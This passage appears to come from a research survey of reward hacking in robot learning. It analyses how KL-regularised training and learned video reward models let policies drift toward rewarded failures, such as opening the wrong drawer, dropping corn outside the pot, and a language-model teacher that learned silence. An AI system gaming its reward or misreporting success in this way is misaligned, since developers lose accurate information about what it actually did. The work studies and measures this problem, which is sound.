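| Second | 20 | 25% | 75% | under 1% |

In the first case, the success rate rises from 17 to 30 per cent, but the robot also opens the wrong drawer in 23 per cent of attempts, up from 14. A developer who tracked only the success rate would miss the second increase. The reward model ranks the two outcomes correctly on average, but it scores success only 0.03 higher, a difference that matters only under very strong optimisation. On these figures, wrong-object failures keep growing until 1/β is about 9, when they make up 37 per cent of attempts.

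In the second case, the success rate rises and then falls. It rises as long as a success's score of 0.63 exceeds the policy's current average. That average climbs as the low-scoring clumsy failures disappear, and it passes 0.63 when 1/β is about 5.7. Until then, successes and wrong-object failures both become more common at the expense of clumsy failures. After that, wrong-object failures displace successes too, which is easier to notice, at least for a developer who measures success independently of the reward.

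A developer can move from one regime to the other without changing any settings. Suppose each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference and keeps 1/β at 5. The exponentials multiply, so four rounds give the same result as a single round at 1/β = 20. Success in the second example would rise from 23 per cent to 45 after the first round, then fall to 40, 33 and 25. This compounding doesn't occur if the penalty always uses the original pretrained policy as its reference. RECAP falls between these two cases because its reference mixes human demonstrations with earlier policies' attempts.

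The spread of scores matters too. If a fifth of the other failures scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0, their mean would still be 0.18, but at 1/β = 2 their multiplier would be 2.0 instead of 1.4. Under strong optimisation, mean scores hardly matter, and whichever outcome makes up the very top of the score range takes over.

### What a pretrained policy can prevent

Reweighting cannot create behaviour that the reference policy never shows, but it can make a rare bad outcome more common. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no outcome can become more than e^(1/β) times as common as it was. That limit is a factor of about 7 at 1/β = 2 and 148 at 1/β = 5. If a policy trained on human demonstrations tipped a brick over once in a million attempts, then at 1/β = 5 the reweighted policy would do so less than twice in 10,000. At 1/β = 20 the limit is a factor of 485 million, which is too high to protect against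 this outcome.

That is reassuring about the bizarre tricks of older simulated robots, but much less so about wrong-object failures. If a policy already opens the wrong drawer in 14 per cent of attempts, that rate has to rise only about sevenfold for it to happen every time.

The reference policy also matters when the reward is only pass or fail. Outcomes that earn the same reward keep their ratio, so the result depends on how often the reference policy passes the check properly compared with how often it passes improperly. A policy that delivers the mug in half its attempts and passes by sweeping it out of the camera's view in one in a thousand will end up sweeping in about one in 500. A weak policy that does each in one attempt per hundred will end up sweeping half the time. On this account, good demonstrations before reinforcement learning are a safeguard. That safeguard is weakest on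 the hardest tasks, where developers have most to gain from reinforcement learning.

These predictions describe an ideal optimum. A real network shares its parameters across situations, so a change that raises the reward in one scene alters movements in others, and small random variations can lead to techniques that appear in no demonstration. The robot that learned to wiggle a connector into its port had no demonstrations of wiggling to reweight. Luo and colleagues therefore call the formula a first-order description of full fine-tuning. In their runs, it correctly predicted the direction of every statistically significant change, but its estimates of the size were sometimes far off.

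### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely to keep a policy where its reward is trustworthy if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of one larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

If the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion attempts. A policy that gets such a reward once in every hundred attempts gains at least 10 in average reward, with a divergence from the reference of about 0.15. A policy that gets a reward above a million once in every 100,000 attempts also gains at least 10, but its divergence is only 0.0003. A policy can therefore keep the gain while its divergence shrinks towards zero, if the reward errors it produces become ever rarer and larger. It does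 no more useful work than before, because it behaves normally in nearly all attempts. If the chance fell as e^−t instead, each of these policies would have a divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

Kwa and colleagues' catastrophe theorem mostly doesn't carry over to robots, because the rewards are bounded. Robometer outputs a probability, a success label is 0 or 1, and Amin and colleagues scale their values to between −1 and 0. Such scores have no extreme values for a policy to chase, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. Their proof for policies also assumes that actions have fully predictable results, which is true of adding a word to a text but not of a gripper pulling at a shirt. The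 most likely exception is a simulator that rewards something unbounded, such as speed or distance, and has a physics fault that occasionally sends an object flying.

The reassuring theorem fits no better, because Robometer's errors depend heavily on the outcome and a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Measured against a perfect score of 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, its average error for the first drawer policy was −0.36 on successes, +0.61 on wrong-object failures and +0.18 on other failures. A bounded reward prevents the extreme case but not the ordinary one, as in the second drawer example, where scores between 0 and 1 were enough to produce 75 per cent wrong-object failures.

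Kwa and colleagues also tested reward models for language and found that their scores looked light-tailed. A policy that used even the best adversarial text they found in 1 per cent of its answers would gain less than 0.03 in reward, despite a KL divergence of about 13. They concluded that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on such reward models has worked as well as it has.

### Staying close to an imitator

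The reference policy in a VLA imitates people, which creates a problem even without extreme rewards. Imitation training makes the network give a reasonable probability to whatever the operators did, but it doesn't guarantee a low probability for everything they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which an operator never takes some harmful action but the imitator takes it with a tiny probability. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operator.

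Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its demonstrations and favours simpler ones. One such explanation is that the operators behave normally until some new event occurs, then do whatever maximises the reward. The imitator cannot rule this out before the event, because it fits the recordings as well as the truth does. A policy can then switch to near-maximal reward when the event occurs, and the total divergence this requires depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the goal. The bound does not depend on how careful the operators were. More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet occurred, which happens extremely slowly. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so bounding the reward does not prevent this.

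Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a language model. The model played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a strict limit on total divergence over the conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural), the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because after that silence was the most likely continuation. Another language model preferred the original teacher's conversations 89 per cent of the time. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher also moved towards silence, although Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e^10) would look like that.

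A VLA is not an ideal reasoner, and neither was this language model. The condition about novelty holds, since a robot in a stranger's kitchen meets unprecedented situations all the time. A robot's equivalent of silence might be holding a pose that a reward model scores highly, as OpenAI's hovering hand did. Robots mostly lack the search needed to find such behaviours, because training can only reinforce what the policy has already tried. A few hundred real attempts are unlikely to produce a behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000, but millions of simulated attempts might.

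The experiment also shows that, in practice, the total divergence matters more than the divergence per step, because robots make many decisions. Even a small allowance of 0.1 nats for each one-second chunk adds up to 6 nats in a minute. Making an outcome certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is its original probability, so 6 nats could be enough for something that originally happened once in 400 attempts. Luo and colleagues' trained drawer policies diverged from their starting point by more than 2 nats per decision, or over 150 nats across the 75 decisions in an attempt. (Their training limited the size of each update but not the total divergence.) By contrast, raising wrong-object failures from 17 to 75 per cent in the second drawer example takes a divergence of only 1.1 nats between the two sets of outcomes. Most of a policy's divergence evidently comes from details of movement,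 and a limit loose enough to allow for those details can hardly restrain which drawer the robot opens.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the demonstrations would give it, and asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. A fine-tuned policy that stayed close to this reference would be guaranteed to stay at least as close to the operators' behaviour. Nobody has a practical way to compute the reference policy, though an operator who takes over when a robot gets into trouble provides something similar by hand.

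### Accurate reward models and poor policies

Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fluri and others that low average prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is the policy's shortfall from the best achievable policy. This is unsurprising given the reweighting formula, because developers measure average error before training, and training then changes which attempts are common.

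Even if a reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality, selecting for high scores can still fail to select for quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a bell curve, and the model is exact for very good and very bad attempts but noisy for middling ones. As the score required to keep an attempt rises, the kept attempts end up being of only average quality, because nearly all the extreme scores belong to middling attempts that the model overrated. A video model would have similar errors if it could recognise a finished fold or a crumpled heap but was unreliable on anything in between.

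The classic measurements of the problem come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed

R = d (a − b ln d)

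where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, a policy that goes on to 7.4 times the divergence at the peak has lost the whole gain. Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score. The KL penalty did not measurably improve it at a given divergence, and worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train no separate reward model.

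Gao and colleagues also showed that independent, light-tailed noise in the reward would slow the gain in gold score but never reverse it. The gold score can therefore decline only if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed or correlated with poor quality. The reward errors for the second drawer policy are of the latter kind, since the policy's highest average score went to a failure.

### Advantage conditioning as reweighting

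An explicit KL penalty is awkward to apply to a model like π*0.6. It generates continuous movements by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action over several steps, and no exact formula gives the probability of the result. Conditioning on advantage, as RECAP does, achieves a similar effect by imitation. Amin and colleagues begin from the reweighting formula for single actions,

π(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · exp( A(o, a)/β )

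and replace the exponential with the probability that the action counts as an improvement. With a threshold, the answer is yes or no.

This changes how errors in the value function spread. The exponential formula gives a greatly overestimated action far more weight than a slightly overestimated one, while the threshold counts both as positive. By Bayes' rule, the threshold can make an action at most 1/p times as common, where p is the share of actions that qualify in that situation. The limit is 2.5 times where 40 per cent qualify and 10 times where 10 per cent do. These factors multiply over an attempt, so if 10 per cent qualify at each of three decisions, a particular sequence could become up to 1,000 times as common.

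The limit disappears if developers sharpen the preference when they run the robot. The sharpened policy is

π(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · [ π_ref(a | I, o) / π_ref(a | o) ]^w

where I means that the action cleared the threshold and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, which in the earlier shirt example raised the share of shoulder-seam grips from 40 to 67 per cent. At w = 2 the share is 86 per cent, and at w = 5 it is 99.

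With continuous movements, strong guidance can also push the policy past the good examples. Suppose that arm speeds in the data follow a bell curve, and that the speeds of positive actions follow the same curve shifted half a standard deviation faster. Guidance of strength w then raises the average speed by w/2 standard deviations. At w = 6, the typical movement is three standard deviations above the reference average, a speed that the reference policy reaches about once in 740 actions. Strong guidance therefore favours movements at the edge of what the robot has learned, where the value function has few recordings to learn from and is least able to judge advantages. Where Amin and colleagues used extra guidance, they kept w between about 1.5 and 2.5.

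## How accurate learned reward models are on recorded attempts

The drawer calculations used scores from Robometer, one of several models that developers have built to replace human judges. Such models are usually tested on recorded attempts with known outcomes, by counting how often the model's judgment matches the outcome. The best models are now right most of the time on some robots, but they do worse on others and on tasks that depend on physical contact. A model with a good overall rate can still mark one kind of failure as a success nearly every time.

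### Why developers want a model to judge

Labelling one round of RECAP practice on box assembly by hand could mean watching up to 160 hours of robot work, since the round produced 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an open reward model of the same name and estimates that it could score 68,555 public recordings, about 501 hours of video, in roughly five hours on one graphics processor. The scoring would cost about 19 cents per thousand attempts, excluding video handling.

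A person usually judges an attempt once, at the end, whereas a reward model can score every frame, which makes it easier to credit particular actions. The older alternative to human labels is a hand-written reward formula, like the one that led Popov's arm to flip its brick.

### RoboReward: a grade from 1 to 5

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on 45,072 graded examples. The resulting models take the instruction and a video of the whole attempt, and return a grade from 1 to 5. A 5 means the final state meets every requirement, and a 4 means it misses one minor requirement. A 3 means the robot made good progress but violated a major requirement. A 2 means there was a small, insufficient change, and a 1 means there was no relevant change.

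Most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so the team had to create failures. They made some by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the new instruction is to clean the pot. They made others by cutting successful videos short. Natural failures came from RoboArena, a project in which people test policies on real robots at several laboratories and score the results.

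A person checked each of the 2,831 examples in the test set. The larger RoboReward model was off by an average of 0.67 grades, the best result among 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. The larger RoboReward model's error varied a lot within the test set, and on recordings of one two-armed robot it was 1.39 grades.

Average error also doesn't show whether a model's mistakes are harmless or harmful. A model that is one grade off on two attempts in three has an average error of 0.67. So does a model that grades five attempts in six correctly and gives the sixth a 5 when it deserved a 1, but the second would be far more dangerous as a training reward. Wan and colleagues point out that one of the errors Lee's team found in frontier models was scoring a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

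The manufactured failures may also make RoboReward look more accurate than it is. Fine-tuning cut the larger model's error by 26 per cent on the test examples built from demonstrations, but by only 9 per cent on the 1,000 RoboArena examples, where the failures came from real policies. The model may have partly learned to recognise the team's way of making failures.

### Robometer: comparisons between attempts

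A successful attempt is easy to rank above a failed one, though it is hard to say how much progress the failed one had made at each moment. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore give the smaller Qwen3-VL model an instruction and two videos, and train it to predict which video shows the job done better. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain a video that matches the instruction and one of a different task, or a normal video and one that the team has partly rewound, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

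The model also learns to predict progress from 0 to 1 at each frame, and the probability that the task is complete. Once trained, it needs only one video. Its training data contains more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of them in the training data. On successful attempts, the progress it predicted had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time. They also used Kendall's τ to measure how well it ranked failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean it ordered 82 per cent of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

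The two measures capture different abilities, since a reward model can apparently follow a successful attempt very closely and still be poor at telling it from a failure. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels had almost the same correlation with time, 0.93, but a ranking score of only 0.31.

Robometer gave a high score to opening the wrong drawer in Luo's experiments, even though training on mismatched tasks should teach it that this earns nothing. The reason may be that the team draws the mismatched pairs from across the whole dataset, so most presumably differ in obvious ways and few would contrast two drawers of the same cabinet.

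### Labels from the clock

Robometer's progress labels come from elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a demonstration is labelled 0.5. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive all their labels from elapsed time. They train three separate models from Qwen3-VL on recordings from 24 sources, covering real robots, human hands and simulators. The first compares two frames and returns +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is. The second rates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third answers yes or no to whether the task is complete. Each works from single frames, sometimes with the first frame of the attempt for context.

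The progress model's estimate was within 0.2 of the clock's label for 51 per cent of test frames, against 42 per cent for Qwen3-VL without the extra training. Its average error was 0.30, which is weak. Answering 0.5 every time would give an average error of about 0.27 if the test frames are spread evenly over each recording, as the training frames are. The completion model was right 69.4 per cent of the time, against 69.2 per cent for the untuned model.

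Some of this disagreement probably comes from using elapsed time to measure progress, since an operator can pause for seconds without getting closer to the goal. When checked against information from a simulator, the progress model did much better, with an AUC of 0.87 on attempts by a policy that had only imitated demonstrations. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.

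Value functions that forecast time to completion, such as the one in π*0.6, use the same idea. According to Wan and colleagues, a system built by Ghasemipour and others in 2025 derives both its reward and its success detector from a forecast of the steps remaining. If the forecast falls from 80 steps to 60, the policy has made progress, and a forecast near zero can count as success. VLAC, another 2025 system, is trained on about 300,000 human and robot recordings to predict how much progress separates one image from another.

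In tests by Liang and colleagues, VLAC's predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 with elapsed time on unfamiliar recordings, and a ranking score of 0.08. Robometer's developers chose that test, so it may understate VLAC's accuracy. Failed attempts are a more general problem for time-based labels, because an attempt that never finishes has no time to completion. RECAP solves this with a penalty for failure, but the penalty requires the human success labels that developers hoped to avoid.

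### How often failed attempts pass

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model identifies correctly. Gemini 3 Flash did best at 77 per cent, and GPT-4o reached 69 per cent. The larger RoboReward model reached 62 per cent, below the 67.5 per cent of the untuned model it came from. All five models built to detect robot failures scored lower than the models they were tuned from, two of them by less than half a percentage point.

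No model exceeded 60 per cent on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact. In a wide shot, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer cannot detect contact forces or grasp stability.

One FailBench source consists of 30 recordings of a robot arm in a kitchen, all of them failures. Gemini 3 Flash classified 18 of them as successes in the main test and 13 in a separate run. GPT-4o classified 14 as successes, and RoboReward classified all 30 as successes. With so few recordings, Gemini's 18 errors in the main test are compatible with a true error rate of about 42 to 75 per cent.

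*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) collects further figures and concludes that learned judges tend to err by passing failed attempts. The vision-language model that monitors attempts in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Another detector passed 26 per cent of failures on a pick-and-place task. Its developers removed those errors by rewriting its instructions, but it then recognised only 69 per cent of successes. On recordings of real robots, changing only the vocabulary of the task description switched GPT-5.1's grade between pass and fail in 15 per cent of cases. Dedicated reward models were much more stable.

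Chen's October 2026 comparison includes the newest frontier models. It uses two sets of attempts. One came from the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also supplied some of RoboJev's training data, and the other came from eight settings that RoboJev had not trained on.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, eight other settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 78% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 79% |
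| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 74% |
| RoboJev | 95% | 78% |
| Robometer | 68% | 60% |

The comparison is uneven because the frontier models received four frames per attempt, RoboJev received ten or more, and Robometer received the full video. The frontier models also did worse in the other settings, which RoboJev's fine-tuning can't explain, so those attempts must be harder to judge or their labels less reliable. Robometer's low figures partly reflect the 0.5 cutoff that Chen applied to every model. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, was a respectable 0.82 in the eight settings.

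Balanced accuracy doesn't measure whether a model errs more often by accepting failures or by rejecting successes. A model that scores 78 per cent could label anywhere from none to 44 per cent of the failures as successes. The bias towards success is common, but RoboJev tended to underestimate the chance of success in unfamiliar settings, and two of the FailBench models answered "failure" to almost everything.

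To see where the bias comes from, Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B, an open model, produced before its verdicts. The reasoning often included a doubt, but the model passed the attempt anyway, as though failure had to be proved. In one case the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. The team also had the impression that models mostly catch wrong-object failures and miss physical ones. Luo's drawer results are a clear exception, and they are stronger evidence because Navasardyan's team looked at a small, informal selection of errors, mostly from one model.

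People cannot judge every attempt either. One person who labelled 200 public recordings for Chen found 65 too unclear to judge. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures, but a robot in training would still need a reward for attempts like them.

### Cheap verdicts and trustworthy verdicts

In their survey, Wan and colleagues compare ways of scoring robot behaviour on two properties. Availability covers how cheap a verdict is, how early in an attempt it arrives and how often a developer can ask for one. Credibility is how much a high score reveals about whether the robot did the task. The survey sorts the methods into four families:

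- Human judges are closest to what people want from the task, but slow and expensive.
- Written rules and formal checks are cheap to repeat once a computer knows where the objects are, and reliable only as far as the rule captures the task.
- Learned models can score almost any video as often as needed, but their accuracy depends on how closely that video resembles their training data.
- Signals from inside the policy or its world model, such as how uncertain it is about its next action, cost almost nothing. They measure how familiar a situation is to the model, so a familiar-looking failure can score well.

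In *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues find that credibility falls as availability rises across these families. This is a pattern in their classification, not a measured law, and particular models can improve on both counts. RoboJev, for example, matched far more expensive frontier models for cents. But the risk in replacing human labels is that the methods that can supply a reward at every step also have the least evidence behind them.

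A developer needs more evidence for a reward model when its score steers a search than when it only sorts existing attempts. Wan and colleagues classify selecting recordings for a training set and ranking finished policies as sorting. A mistake in either use may put a failure into the training data or lead a developer to release the wrong policy, but ordinary accuracy is a fair guide to how often that will happen. They place rewarding a policy during training and deciding at run time whether a robot may carry out an action in the group that needs more evidence.

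Using a reward model only to sort recorded attempts can still move the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. This happens when a developer keeps the highest-scoring attempts, retrains the policy on them and repeats the process over several rounds.

### What an overall rate can hide

A reward model can test well and then fail in training. Suppose one passes 95 per cent of successes, 90 per cent of wrong-object failures, and 2 per cent of easy failures such as a dropped mug. The developer tests it on 1,000 attempts by the starting policy. Training then removes most of the easy failures, and the developer tests the same reward model on 1,000 new attempts by the trained policy.

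| | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 500 | 600 |
| Easy failures | 450 | 50 |
| Wrong-object failures | 50 | 350 |
| Attempts that the model passes | 53% | 89% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 92% | 65% |

The reward model has not changed, but its accuracy has fallen from 92 to 65 per cent. The policy's success rate as measured by the reward model has risen by 36 percentage points, while its true success rate has risen by only 10.

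AUC hides the problem in the same way, because it is an average over the kinds of failure in the test. If successes outscore easy failures 99 per cent of the time and wrong-object failures only half the time, then

AUC = 0.99 · (1 − h) + 0.50 · h

where h is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. For the starting policy h is 10 per cent and the AUC is 0.94. For the trained policy h is 87.5 per cent and the AUC is 0.56, barely better than chance.

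Published scores depend on the mix of successes and failures in the test. RoboFAC, one of the models in FailBench, had a published accuracy of 80.6 per cent on a test in which 79.7 per cent of attempts were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, it classified 58 of the 60 as failures.

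Static tests are still useful for ruling out bad reward models. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of policies trained with it. Agreement can also rise as a policy improves. The completion model of Wu and colleagues had an AUC of 0.66 on attempts by the starting policy and 0.80 on attempts by a policy after reinforcement learning. But a static test cannot establish whether agreement will rise or fall for a particular model and task. Wan and colleagues therefore ask developers to report false positives separately, to say what kind of attempts they tested on, and to measure the error again on attempts from the end of training.

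### Judges that the policy never trained against

Wan and colleagues, whose search ended in July 2026, found no shared benchmark of how easily a policy can exploit different robot reward models. Each team reported on its own model. The closest benchmark since then is CriticHack, published in October 2026, in which Luo and colleagues evaluate visual rewards while policies optimise against them, but it has not yet become a common standard. Chen's comparison, published the same month, covers 29 combinations of model and input format but tests only agreement with known outcomes, and Chen says that RoboJev's effect as a training reward remains unmeasured.

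Wan and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need to wait for a benchmark. The developer sets aside a panel of reward models that play no part in training, then scores attempts from the first and last versions of the policy twice, with the training model and with the panel. The result is a ratio:

transfer = (gain according to the panel) / (gain according to the training model)

If the training model's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.35 to 0.45, the ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so a quarter of the apparent improvement shows up in the panel's scores. A negative ratio means the policy's panel score fell while its training reward rose. The ratio is unreliable when the training gain is small, so the developer should report both gains with it. The panel can also recheck the attempts the training model passed at each stage, and a rising share of rejections would be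 an early warning.

The check works only if the panel makes different errors from the training model. RoboReward, Robometer and the Large Reward Models are all built on versions of Qwen3-VL, so a panel made up of them may share errors. On FailBench, excluding two models that labelled nearly every attempt a failure, the other 11 all misjudged the same 59 attempts. That is under 3 per cent of the benchmark, but if a policy learned to produce more attempts like the failures among them, both the training model and the panel would count those attempts as successes. Human labels on a small sample from each stage of training could catch this, but would require some of the work that reward models were meant to save.

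## Experiments that train robot policies against learned rewards

A reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts matters less than how a policy behaves after training on the model's scores. To find out, researchers must train a policy and measure the outcome independently of the reward, for example by checking a drawer's position in the simulator. Training a second copy of the same starting policy on a correct reward also helps, because any consistent difference between the two policies must then come from the reward.

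### Reward without success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards*, published in June 2026, includes an assembly task in which a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, the team showed Qwen3-VL frames from the attempt so far, asked whether the robot had finished, and rewarded the policy if the answer was yes. Over five training runs, the policy collected more and more reward but never put the nut on the peg.

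The cause was that Qwen3-VL often answered yes too early, for instance while the arm was still lifting the nut. The team measured this by cutting three successful demonstrations into clips, each ending one step later than the last. The model answered yes for 5.3 per cent of the clips that ended before the nut was in place, but for only 0.6 per cent of those that showed the finished job. An unfinished moment was therefore about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one, which gave the policy a strong incentive to stay in the unfinished part of the task.

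The team's repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the model alone and rewrites the question. A second vision-language model receives a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the first model misjudged, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the proposal if it improves

O(p) = TNR(p) + 0.01 · TPR(p)

where p is the instruction, TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Nearly all the weight is on avoiding false successes. This objective has a loophole of its own, since an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The team therefore runs ten searches of 100 steps each and keeps the best result.

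On the nut task, the new instruction eliminated false successes and raised the share of finished clips that the model accepted to 14.9 per cent. On the task of placing a can in a container, false successes fell from 26.1 per cent to zero, but the share of finished clips accepted also fell, from 100 to 68.8 per cent. That is probably a good trade-off for training, because missing a success slows learning but doesn't teach the wrong behaviour, as a false success does.

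The new instructions also raised the policies' success rates on four simulated tasks, by up to 40 per cent. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy did almost as well as one trained on the simulator's true reward. In these runs, the policy received a reward only at the end of each attempt. Even the original instructions then produced some successes, so the nut example, which gave a reward at every step, is an extreme case. RoboReward's scores produced no useful policy in this set-up, perhaps because RoboReward was trained on data from real robots and the test used a simulator.

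The search found some odd instructions. When the task is only to close a box with its lid, one instruction requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table, and another requires a green dot to be visible on top. These instructions presumably fit how the three demonstrations happened to end. Policies trained with them did about as well as those trained with the main instruction, but a search over so few examples can easily replace one proxy with another.

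The team also trained a real Franka arm to put a lid on a pot. With the rewritten instruction, it succeeded as often as it did when trained on a hand-written rule and, after 100 attempts, about 20 per cent more often than with the original instruction. The rule, which was also the measure of success, checked only whether the gripper had come within a few centimetres of a target position. All of these policies were small networks trained for a single task, so the experiments show how a bad reward can affect such networks but not how a VLA would respond to one.

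### False successes while a VLA practises

Liang and colleagues come closer to answering that question, because they used π0. Their version was trained on DROID, a collection of recordings from Franka arms, and they did not change its weights. π0 produces movements by refining random noise. They used a method called DSRL to train a small network to choose that noise, so the network can steer π0 towards its better movements.

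The robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. π0 succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts. The robot then practised for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, and people intervened only to reset the scene. At each step, a reward model produced a progress score between 0 and 1, and the program subtracted 1, so any score below 1 became a penalty. The reward model also determined when the robot had succeeded, which ended the attempt and stopped the penalties. A false success therefore rewarded the wrong behaviour and ended the attempt before the robot could complete the task.

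Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model.

| | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| True successes detected in practice | 6 | 18 |
| Failures marked as successes in practice | 45 | 0 |
| Success on the bowl task afterwards | 55% | 85% |
| Success on a two-stage task afterwards | 20% | 70% |

Of the 51 successes that RoboReward reported, 45 were false. It often gave the highest score when the robot moved some object other than the bowl. The policy's success rate still rose from 20 to 55 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that rate might have been satisfied with the reward model. The difference between 55 and 85 per cent is uncertain because each figure comes from only 20 attempts, and two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in 12.

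The results were clearer on the two-stage task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time before training. The penalty was 2 per step in the first stage and 1 in the second, which gave the policy an incentive to reach the second stage. π0 tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often scored this as a perfect 5, and the program moved on to the lid. After training, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

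This looks like specification gaming by a VLA on a real robot. But Liang and colleagues don't report how often the corn missed the pot before and after practice, so training may have taught the robot this behaviour or merely failed to correct it.

Robometer's developers ran this comparison, and its clean record on the bowl task doesn't hold for every task. When Luo and colleagues applied the same success test to simulated drawer attempts, it classed 73 per cent of the real successes as successes, along with 89 per cent of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer. It also stopped the wrong-drawer attempts about 60 steps sooner on average, so they would incur fewer penalties when every step carries one.

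### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

CriticHack is the most careful of these studies. The scores in the earlier drawer calculations came from it, and Luo and colleagues also ran the training that those calculations were meant to predict. An attempt succeeded if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer, which was already ajar, by more than another 20 mm.

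The policy was a diffusion policy, which, like π0, turns noise into movements. Each training run used PPO for 5,040 attempts. At the end of each attempt, the reward model received eight frames and the instruction, and its score was the only reward. The control runs were identical, except that the reward was the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The team tested each trained policy from the same 512 random starting seeds and read the outcomes from the simulator, which the reward models never had access to.

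| Starting policy | Reward | Change in successes (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| First | Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| First | RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| First | True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Second | Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Second | True completion, paid step by step | +13.3 | −1.6 |

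The policy started with a success rate of 17 per cent and a wrong-object failure rate of 14 per cent. Training on Robometer raised both by about the same amount, while training on true completion raised the success rate but changed wrong-object failures only within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the reward must be responsible for the difference. All five Robometer runs showed the effect, as did three repeat runs with new random seeds. Over eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 percentage points more wrong-object failures than true completion, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

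The second starting policy is weaker evidence because the team had already trained it on RoboReward and Robometer scores. In a small test, one of those earlier steps had raised wrong-object failures from 1 to 7 in 32 attempts. Results from this policy do show where the new failures came from. Training had mostly taught a clumsy robot to open drawers, but not to choose the right one. Across five runs, Luo and colleagues compared the outcome from each seed before and after training. In 302 cases a clumsy failure became a success, and in 189 a clumsy failure became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

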